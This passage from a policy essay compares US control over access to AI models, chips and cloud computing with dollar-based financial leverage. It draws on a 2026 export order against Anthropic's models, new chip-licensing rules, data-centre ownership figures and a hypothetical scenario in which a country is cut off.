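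Macron promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. But much of this hedging had begun before the order. Canada had announced a $2.3 billion AI strategy, including its own computing infrastructure, on 4 June, and the European Commission had also presented its plans for technological independence before the cut-off. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, counts some 135 government-funded projects in 46 countries to build national AI. The June order gave their supporters a better argument, but most of the projects did not start because of it.

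Kerry was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed that the United States was monitoring the internet. President Obama reassured Americans that one of the surveillance programmes did not apply to them, which alarmed people in other countries. Kerry thinks the June order made a similar mistake by treating allies as adversaries. He recalls that European distrust outlasted the reforms that followed the leaks.

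Competitors were quick to advertise their own products. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model that customers could run on their own computers. The Japanese company Sakana AI promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

### The trusted-partner scheme

At the summit's opening dinner, several delegations talked with American officials, mainly Lutnick, about a way around the ban. Under the proposal, a limited number of "trusted partners" outside the United States would get access to advanced American models. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) cites a diplomat who said the partners could be countries or companies. A partner government might be able to negotiate for everyone in its country, whereas individual companies would each depend on American approval.

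At the G7 summit, Macron said he expected progress within weeks on broadening access (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). In their joint statement, the leaders asked officials to study how advanced AI might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. Nine days after the summit, Lutnick's second letter allowed "trusted partners" to return to Mythos 5, but none of the approved organisations was foreign.

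The scheme had the same weakness as the waivers European governments sought for their companies in 2018. It would have given some foreigners access, but the United States would have decided whom to trust and for how long.

### What the companies and governments have agreed since

Lutnick attached conditions when he lifted the controls. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick said Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. Anthropic trained a new safeguard that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. No foreign government was a party to these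 arrangements.

The US government had given Anthropic an order, but it made only a request to OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. On 26 June, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners approved by the government, and postponed the public release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company did not consider this process quite optimal. OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that refused. In July, Kessler told Congress that developers now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they did not follow the voluntary scheme. Banks had learned a similar lesson from the fine for BNP Paribas.

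In July, the government reportedly began requiring Anthropic and OpenAI to get its approval for the lists of partners that could use their cybersecurity models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this to a CNBC report based on two unnamed sources. The White House said that participation was voluntary. Anthropic had planned to offer Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, so the approval process also affected foreign companies and agencies.

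Britain's access to American models proved uncertain in September, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. The institute tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, and had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the June release. A senior official explained the request by saying, "Because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had already limited its next model, Mythos 5.1, to American organisations. In October the administration reportedly withdrew the request (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*). This allowed the companies to share their models with Britain again but did not oblige them to.

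A new Commerce rule, in force since 19 November, requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. This extends the old chip controls to customers who rent computing power over the internet. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the United States fears that buyers there will pass them on. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exception for companies with headquarters in the United States, so an American company in Malaysia can import chips without the licence that a Malaysian company needs.

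The Commerce Department's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. The Treasury, which runs financial sanctions, is now helping to decide who may use American chips.

As of early December 2026, no public agreement seemed to give allied governments a right to keep using an American model, or even to be warned before losing access.

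### A safety measure or a "kill switch"

Christakis criticizes the June order, but he thinks the many European politicians who called it a "kill switch" aimed at Europe misread it. In his view, officials wanted the model offline for everyone because they feared cyberattacks, and they first asked Anthropic to withdraw it for all users, including Americans. When the company did not, they looked for a law that would work at once. Export controls were available, but they apply only to foreigners. The emergency powers act requires a threat largely from abroad, and no law lets the government recall an AI model as it might recall a drug. The order's focus on nationality was therefore probably a side effect of the law. The ban also ended in less than three weeks.

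This is the most convincing reading of 12 June, but one part of the argument is weak. Americans lost Fable 5 only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners. If it could have checked customers' nationality, it could have obeyed the order and kept its American customers, and a company that learns to do this will make it easier to limit the next ban to foreigners. Later events also fit the safety explanation less well. On 26 June the government trusted more than 100 American organisations with Mythos 5 but none from allied countries, and in September it tried to keep new models from a British institute whose job is to make AI safer. The administration said it wanted to secure American systems first, which is also a safety motive but puts Americans ahead of allies.

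The charge of coercion depends heavily on motive. In June the United States demanded nothing from France or Canada, whereas in 2018 it had demanded that Total leave Iran. If Christakis is right, the June order interfered with allied users without coercing their governments.

For Pettit and Lovett, by contrast, domination depends on what the stronger party can do and on who controls it. If every official involved on 12 June had thought only of protecting hospitals from hackers, a French company that used Fable 5 would still have lost it overnight, and its government could still have done little except plead with Lutnick. If the officials had instead wanted to frighten Europe, the company would have been no more exposed to their power. Good motives make a government less blameworthy, and perhaps less likely to cut off a friendly country next time, but they don't give that country any control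 over the decision.

The June order is therefore good evidence for two of the three conditions for domination. The United States created a chokepoint within hours, and allied governments had no dependable way to prevent it. The order is much weaker evidence about the third condition, a high exit cost. Fable 5 had been out for three days when access ended, so few people can have come to rely on it, and those who had could return to the model they were using the week before. A hospital that had relied on such a model for network security for five years would have lost much more.

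## How control of AI would resemble or differ from control of the dollar

The June order is a poor guide to what long dependence on American AI would be like. The dollar may be a better one, but only if the two kinds of power work in similar ways. They don't have to match exactly, because the argument from the dollar is that control of AI would be no more objectionable than dollar leverage. Differences that make control of AI milder therefore strengthen the precedent, while those that make it harder to escape, wider in reach or less restrained weaken it.

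### Other users, or a better product

States use the dollar largely because other states do. A government that gives it up alone loses heavily, even if its new currency is just as good. The value of an AI model depends little on who else uses it. For example, a hospital that uses one to read X-rays can switch to another on its own and lose only the difference in quality and the cost of switching.

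Large suppliers still have an advantage in AI. The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders* argues that AI infrastructure tends towards natural monopoly, a market that one supplier can serve more cheaply than several. Training GPT-4 cost OpenAI more than $100 million including staff and research, while answering one more question costs almost nothing. More users also provide more data for improving the next model.

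So far this has concentrated AI in one country rather than in one company. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which squares each supplier's percentage share of a market and adds the results. A market with one supplier scores 10,000, and a market with four equal suppliers scores 2,500. Akimitsu puts the use of leading models at about 1,150 and cloud computing at 1,410, both below the 1,800 above which American regulators call a market highly concentrated.

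These low scores are good for a customer in a dispute with one company, but they help much less against a government, which can send the same order to every company under its jurisdiction. Countries score far higher than companies. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Those two shares alone give a score of 72² + 10² = 5,284.

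A leader in AI also has to keep renewing its lead, whereas the dollar kept its position for decades after 1971 partly because it was already so widely used. Dependence on AI is therefore easier to end at present than dependence on the dollar, which makes the dollar a stronger precedent.

### Models are easier to replace than chips

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, a gap about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In cybersecurity the gap is six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. No other currency is a few months of engineering away from matching the dollar. The euro is weak because too few people outside Europe use it, which engineering can't fix.

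Kimi-K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July, is one possible substitute. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reported that it came third in an independent ranking, behind Claude Fable 5 and a version of GPT-5.6. A government that downloads such a model can keep it permanently. But it can't make Moonshot publish the next one, and if Chinese companies stopped releasing their weights, the substitute would become increasingly outdated.

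Chips are much harder to replace than models. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, the figure could be around 1 per cent by 2028. Because models are easier to replace than the dollar, the precedent is stronger for them. A state that needs new chips has about as few alternatives as one that needs dollars.

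### What stops on the first day

How quickly a cut-off takes effect depends on what the user has:

| What the user relies on | After a cut-off | What the user keeps |
|---|---|---|
| A model on the developer's servers | Answers stop within hours | Nothing of the model |
| Rented cloud computing | Programs stop, and stored data may be out of reach | Copies stored elsewhere |
| Chips already delivered | They keep working | The chips, but perhaps no repairs or updates |
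| Downloaded weights | They keep working | The model as it was |

A provider can cut off access to a hosted model, much as a New York bank can freeze a balance, whereas a chip in a country's own data centre is more like gold in its own vault. The Cairo Review considers hosted access the most effective chokepoint, partly because nobody can take back a chip after delivery.

But a data centre on a country's own territory may have a foreign operator. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, collected public information on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States, worth $360 billion. They found that:

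- American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects but 48 per cent of their value. For projects with AI applications, the share of value was 56 per cent.
- Domestic companies operated 11 per cent of the value, and Chinese companies 5 per cent.
- For 36 per cent of the value, they could not identify any operator.
- Every AI project with available information about its chips used American designs.

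Richardson and colleagues estimated how far American law might reach. They started from an outside estimate that 54 per cent of the world's capacity is in the United States and added 48 per cent of the other 46 per cent, which gives about 76 per cent. Their data end in the third quarter of 2024 and probably miss a lot of Chinese capacity. A rough check using Epoch AI's newer figures gives about 82 per cent, assuming that 72 per cent of AI computing power is in the United States, 10 per cent is in China and American companies operate 56 per cent of the rest.

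Richardson and colleagues stress that control depends on enforcement and the company's cooperation as well as a legal claim. The host country's police can enter the building, but if the operator in Seattle can disable the software remotely, they may secure only idle machines. Canada has committed $2 billion to its own AI infrastructure, yet American cloud companies run key facilities, according to Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend*.

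On speed, the precedent is therefore weaker for states that rent AI than for those that own and run their own chips. Many states have no such chips. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a "Compute South", where countries have enough computing power to run models but not to develop them, and a "Compute Desert", where countries have no meaningful capacity.

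### Questions reveal more than payments

A question to a hosted model can reveal more than a payment message, which contains names, an amount and perhaps a purpose. The question can include a patient's history, a tax inspector's suspicions or a list of weak points in a ministry's network. The company that runs the model can record all of this, and Richardson and colleagues note that the United States and China have laws compelling their companies to hand over data stored abroad.

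Hosting also allows a kind of interference that has no close equivalent in payments, because a bank knows whether its payment arrived, while an AI customer may not notice that a hosted model has changed. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) points out that a provider can reconfigure or limit a hosted model after a customer has started using it. Yang (2026), in *AI时代Token成为“统一度量衡”*, reported a complaint by Huang Wei, a Chinese industry expert, that some AI providers secretly run models at lower precision to save money and that users cannot tell which version they are getting. A government could order something similar for political reasons.

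The United States sees much less of what happens to chips. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Some American policymakers therefore want ways to verify where chips are. Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median equal to about a third of China's computing power. The wide range is a sign of how little outsiders can see. The estimate excludes computing power that Chinese customers rent abroad, which American rules generally allowed at the time.

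The dollar is a weaker precedent for control of hosted AI models because of surveillance. Control of the dollar shows a state whom another government pays, but control of a hosted model could also show it how that government thinks. A state that runs downloaded weights on its own chips can hide its questions from Washington entirely.

### The companies in between

The US government controls dollar payments through a few dozen large banks. It needs even fewer companies to control AI. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

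AI companies have much the same reasons as banks to overcomply, and The Cairo Review says they tend to go further than export rules require. They can also withdraw a service for their own reasons. Just Security gives the example of Elon Musk, whose control over Starlink's satellite internet let him influence the war in Ukraine. A client dropped by a bank can usually still reach the dollar by another route, but a client dropped by a company whose model nobody else can match has no equivalent to turn to.

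AI companies want foreign customers and have more influence in Washington than the Macau bank Banco Delta Asia had. Anthropic got its models back online within three weeks. The role of private firms therefore makes little difference to the precedent, as long as several companies offer models of similar quality.

### Foreign lenders and foreign machines

The United States depends on foreigners for its power over both the dollar and AI. With the dollar, it needs them to keep lending it money, and the biggest lenders are now Asian exporters of manufactured goods. They could lend less, but suddenly selling their dollar assets would lower the value of those they had left.

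In AI, the United States depends on inputs that only a few companies or countries supply. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so that market scores 10,000 on Akimitsu's index. Advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into a working AI chip, scores 8,100 because TSMC, in Taiwan, does nearly 90 per cent of it. Three companies make almost all of the high-speed memory, and China produces nearly all of the world's gallium.

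Akimitsu explains why the threat from such a supplier is that it will withhold the input, rather than raise its price. Suppose packaging is 5 per cent of the cost of a chip. If TSMC doubled its price for packaging, the chip would cost only 5 per cent more, but if TSMC stopped packaging, the chip could not be made.

This gives the Netherlands and Taiwan more leverage than any single user of the dollar has, but using it would be risky. Taiwan, for example, relies on American help against China. Chicago Policy Review also predicts that the more indispensable a foreign supplier becomes, the harder the United States will try to copy it at home.

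Even a country with important companies may have little leverage. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) links companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but finds only one position in production on Swiss territory. Vietnam has one position through companies headquartered there and four in production on its territory. A government might regulate a company headquartered in its country or a factory on its territory, but neither alone gives it control. The United States' own dependence therefore strengthens the precedent only for a handful of states.

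### Beyond foreign payments

Dollar sanctions mostly affect payments across borders. They can cause great harm inside a country, as they have in Iran, but a government under sanctions can still collect taxes and pay teachers in its own currency. Control of AI could directly affect domestic activities like these. Just Security lists power grids, finance, healthcare, logistics and defence among the functions that foreign AI might come to run.

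That governments will come to run public services on AI is still mostly a forecast. According to Project Syndicate (2026), many companies are experimenting with AI but few have rebuilt their operations around it, and governments are probably no faster. If the forecast comes true, it will weaken the dollar as a precedent more than any other difference, because control of a model that marks exams and calculates pensions would give Washington a great deal of power over European schools and pensions, while the dollar gives it little.

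### Losing a model on a Friday

In a hypothetical country of ten million people, the tax office, hospitals and cyber defenders all use the same American-hosted model. At five o'clock on a Friday, the US government orders the model's provider to stop serving foreigners. The figures below for the country's chips are invented.

1. **Friday evening.** The tax office's checks stop, but most of them can wait. Doctors go back to writing their own notes, which takes longer. The cyber defenders are worst off because attackers can keep using open-weight models. Epoch AI found that one such model, GLM-5.3, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.
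2. **Saturday.** The government downloads Kimi-K3. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1,400 gigabytes if it compresses each one to half a byte. Over a fast connection of 10 gigabits a second, the download takes about 19 minutes.
3. **Sunday.** An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy of the model needs at least 18 chips, and a few more for working memory. The national supercomputing centre has 600, and engineers get the first copies running.
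4. **Monday morning.** At peak hours the three services need 3,000 chips, so the government can meet only a fifth of the demand. It reserves the big model for cyber defenders and emergency wards, gives the tax office a smaller one and leaves everyone else waiting.
5. **The following months.** Staff have to rewrite instructions, reconnect databases and check that the new model does not make dangerous mistakes with patients. The government tries to buy more chips, but Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that demand still exceeds supply, and the best ones may need a licence from the government that has just cut it off.

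The country loses a few months' progress in quality, but perhaps most of its capacity. If an American company operates the supercomputing centre, or if the patients' records are in an American cloud service that also stops, the plan may fail on Saturday. It also fails if the hospitals have dismissed the people who used to do the work.

Now suppose the United States leaves the model alone and shuts the country's banks out of dollar clearing. At first the tax office, the hospitals and the cyber defenders work normally, because wages and taxes are paid in the local currency. But imports become harder to pay for. A hospital's supplier in Dubai wants dollars, and payments already on their way may be stuck in New York. Some suppliers will take euros if their banks will risk handling the payment. Within weeks, fuel and certain medicines may run short.

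A government can do much less by itself about losing access to the dollar than about losing access to a hosted AI model. It can download another model, but it can't create dollars that a supplier in Dubai will be able to spend. Regaining dollar access also depends on foreign banks, which may stay away even after Washington reverses its decision, as they did with North Korea's $25 million in 2007. A hosted model could be back within an hour of Washington withdrawing the order that cut it off. Given today's models and how much governments rely on them, most governments should probably fear losing the dollar more.

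### Would a state with far better AI hold back?

The United States can only cut off people who use the dollar, and each time it does so, it gives other users a reason to leave. Overusing this power could therefore weaken it. A state with far better AI might worry less about driving users away, because it could still use its models at home to develop medicines, software and weapons even if every foreign customer left.

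Foreign users of AI also take up computing capacity, which foreign users of dollars do not. Suppose that foreign customers pay American companies $100 billion a year, and that serving them ties up chips that Americans could put to uses worth $60 billion. Driving those customers away would cost the United States $40 billion a year. If better models raised the value of the American uses to $120 billion, the United States would gain $20 billion a year by driving them away.

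The second case is harder to reach than it looks from the numbers. Better models would be worth more to foreigners too, so they would offer more, and companies would normally sell to the highest bidder. Home use would take priority only if it brought benefits that customers don't pay for, such as a military advantage or faster AI research, and if the government made companies take those benefits into account. In 2026 the government put American organisations ahead of allied ones, though it gave security as the reason.

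It is also unclear how long chips will stay scarce. Demand exceeds supply, but new computing capacity is doubling every nine months. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reported that the effective price companies pay for tokens, the small units in which AI models process text and other data, had fallen by 41 per cent since March. Prices can fall while chips remain scarce if each chip does more work. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. If chips become plentiful, serving foreigners will take little computing capacity from Americans, and most of what foreigners pay will be profit.

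Three things still tie American companies to foreigners:

- **Revenue.** Chicago Policy Review says that the companies' growth depends on global adoption. They attracted almost $286 billion of private investment in 2025, and investors presumably expected them to sell to more than one country. But the revenue goes to companies, and a government that is frightened or ambitious enough may accept their losses.
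- **Data.** Foreign users help companies to find mistakes and improve their models in many languages. This tie may loosen, since companies increasingly train new models on data that older models produce.
- **Supplies.** The United States can't make the best chips without Dutch machines and Taiwanese packaging. This is the strongest tie, but it mainly protects the countries that supply something scarce. Better AI might also help the United States to replace them.

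Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a project imagining Europe's future with AI, suggests another protection. It argues that foreign governments will hesitate to restrict a continent that owns a meaningful share of the world's computing power. Such a continent would suffer less from a cut-off and might be able to retaliate, but few mid-sized states could afford that much computing power on their own.

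Control of AI differs from control of the dollar mainly in how easily users can leave. Leaving the dollar while others stay is so costly that the US government has imposed heavy secondary sanctions for more than fifteen years without driving away most of the dollar's users, so the fear of losing them has not restrained it very much. AI customers can leave within months as long as a good substitute exists. Chicago Policy Review, which favours selective controls, warns that broad or unpredictable ones would push allies to build their own systems or move closer to China. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, warned that the chip quotas of January 2025 would help create a rival set of AI technologies led by China. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, reached a similar conclusion and proposed supplying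 partners with computing power just below the most advanced level, so that they stay with American technology.

With a lead of four months, the United States probably has more reason for restraint in AI than with the dollar. If the lead grew to several years, the country might have less reason, because foreigners would have no alternative to American AI and the gains at home would be larger. Pettit and Lovett would say that such restraint never ends domination. It still affects how often people get hurt, but a defence of AI control that relies on restraint also depends on the lead staying small.

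### Tying AI to the dollar

Some American strategists want to combine control of AI with control of the dollar. CSIS's *Turning the AI Revolution into Dollar Dominance*, by Navin Girishankar, proposes a "compute-dollar", under which the United States would license advanced chips only to countries that promise to settle their exports of AI services in dollars or dollar stablecoins. If a company in Abu Dhabi used American chips to run a diagnostic service for a hospital in Berlin, the hospital would have to pay in dollars or stablecoins. When Girishankar wrote, the American chip agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates contained no such condition.

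CSIS's *From the Petrodollar to the Tokendollar*, by Benjamin Jensen, focuses on tokens instead of chips. Jensen wants the dollar to be the normal currency for pricing and settling tokens, with futures contracts that let companies fix the cost of AI in advance. He expects a "tokendollar" to increase demand for dollars and lower the US government's borrowing costs.

Both proposals take the petrodollar as their model. In this account, the United States persuaded Saudi Arabia in 1974 to sell oil for dollars, which kept the dollar dominant for decades. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Petrodollars* does not discuss AI, but it calls much of this history a myth. By 2000, Saudi Arabia's deficits had cancelled out the surpluses it had earned since 1970, and it ran deficits again in 2024 and 2025. Norway and the Gulf's smaller exporters still had surpluses, but the total for all these countries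 was only around $200 billion in 2025, compared with $1.5 trillion for Asia's manufacturing economies. A European company can also change euros into dollars whenever it needs to pay for oil, without building up a large stock of them. If *Petrodollars* is right, pricing AI in dollars would probably help the dollar less than either proposal suggests.

The proposals also have practical problems. Girishankar admits that AI services are hard to track and suggests stablecoins because they leave a record. CSIS's *Can Stablecoins Serve as a Building Block for a Petrodollar Successor?* takes up the same idea. But a stablecoin's ledger records only payments made in that stablecoin, so if the hospital in Berlin paid in euros, the ledger wouldn't show the payment.

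Tokens are also a less reliable unit than barrels. According to Huang, one company can count several times as many tokens as another for the same content. Jensen acknowledges this and wants prices to reflect verified work instead of raw output. Falling prices are another problem. After a 41 per cent drop, customers have to buy about 69 per cent more tokens to spend as many dollars as before, though they may well do so. Roytburg's article describes tokens as starting to trade like a commodity, which would make Jensen's futures market easier to build.

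A Project Syndicate article, republished by the research office of a group of Asian governments, suggests that AI may strengthen the dollar even though no government seems to be directing this. American companies mostly sell computing power for dollars, AI agents may come to pay each other in dollar stablecoins, and the issuers of those stablecoins buy US government debt. The article advises Asian countries to build regional data centres and digital payment systems that use their own currencies.

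The compute-dollar matters more to the precedent than the tokendollar because it includes a threat. Like secondary sanctions, it would regulate payments that involve no American, such as one between Abu Dhabi and Berlin. A country that wanted to leave the dollar would also have to risk its supply of chips. Control of AI would then make the dollar itself harder to leave, and anyone who cited the dollar to defend that control would be defending this added power too.

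### If the lead widened

The comparison so far assumes that open-weight models stay a few months behind. Most of the answers would change if the gap grew to several years:

| Point | Effect on the precedent now | With a much wider American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Source of dependence | Strengthens it, since a state can switch alone | Weakens it, since nothing else would do the same work |
| Substitutes | Strengthen it for models, make little difference for chips | Weaken it for both |
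| Speed of a cut-off | Weakens it for hosted models, strengthens it for owned chips and weights | Weakens it more, since the best models would probably be hosted |
| What the controller sees | Weakens it for hosted models | Weakens it more, as governments would entrust more to those models |
| Private firms | Little difference | Weaken it if only one or two firms have the best models |
| The controller's own dependence | Strengthens it for a few supplier states | Strengthens it less if AI helps to replace those suppliers |
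| Range of choices | Weakens it as public services come to rely on AI | Weakens it more |
| Self-restraint | Strengthens it, since customers can leave | Weakens it |

Chips and weights that a state already has would keep working however wide the lead became, but they would be less useful if rivals and attackers had far better ones. In the Friday cut-off example, the government could still download its substitute in 19 minutes, but its cyber defenders might then face attacks from models several years ahead of their own.
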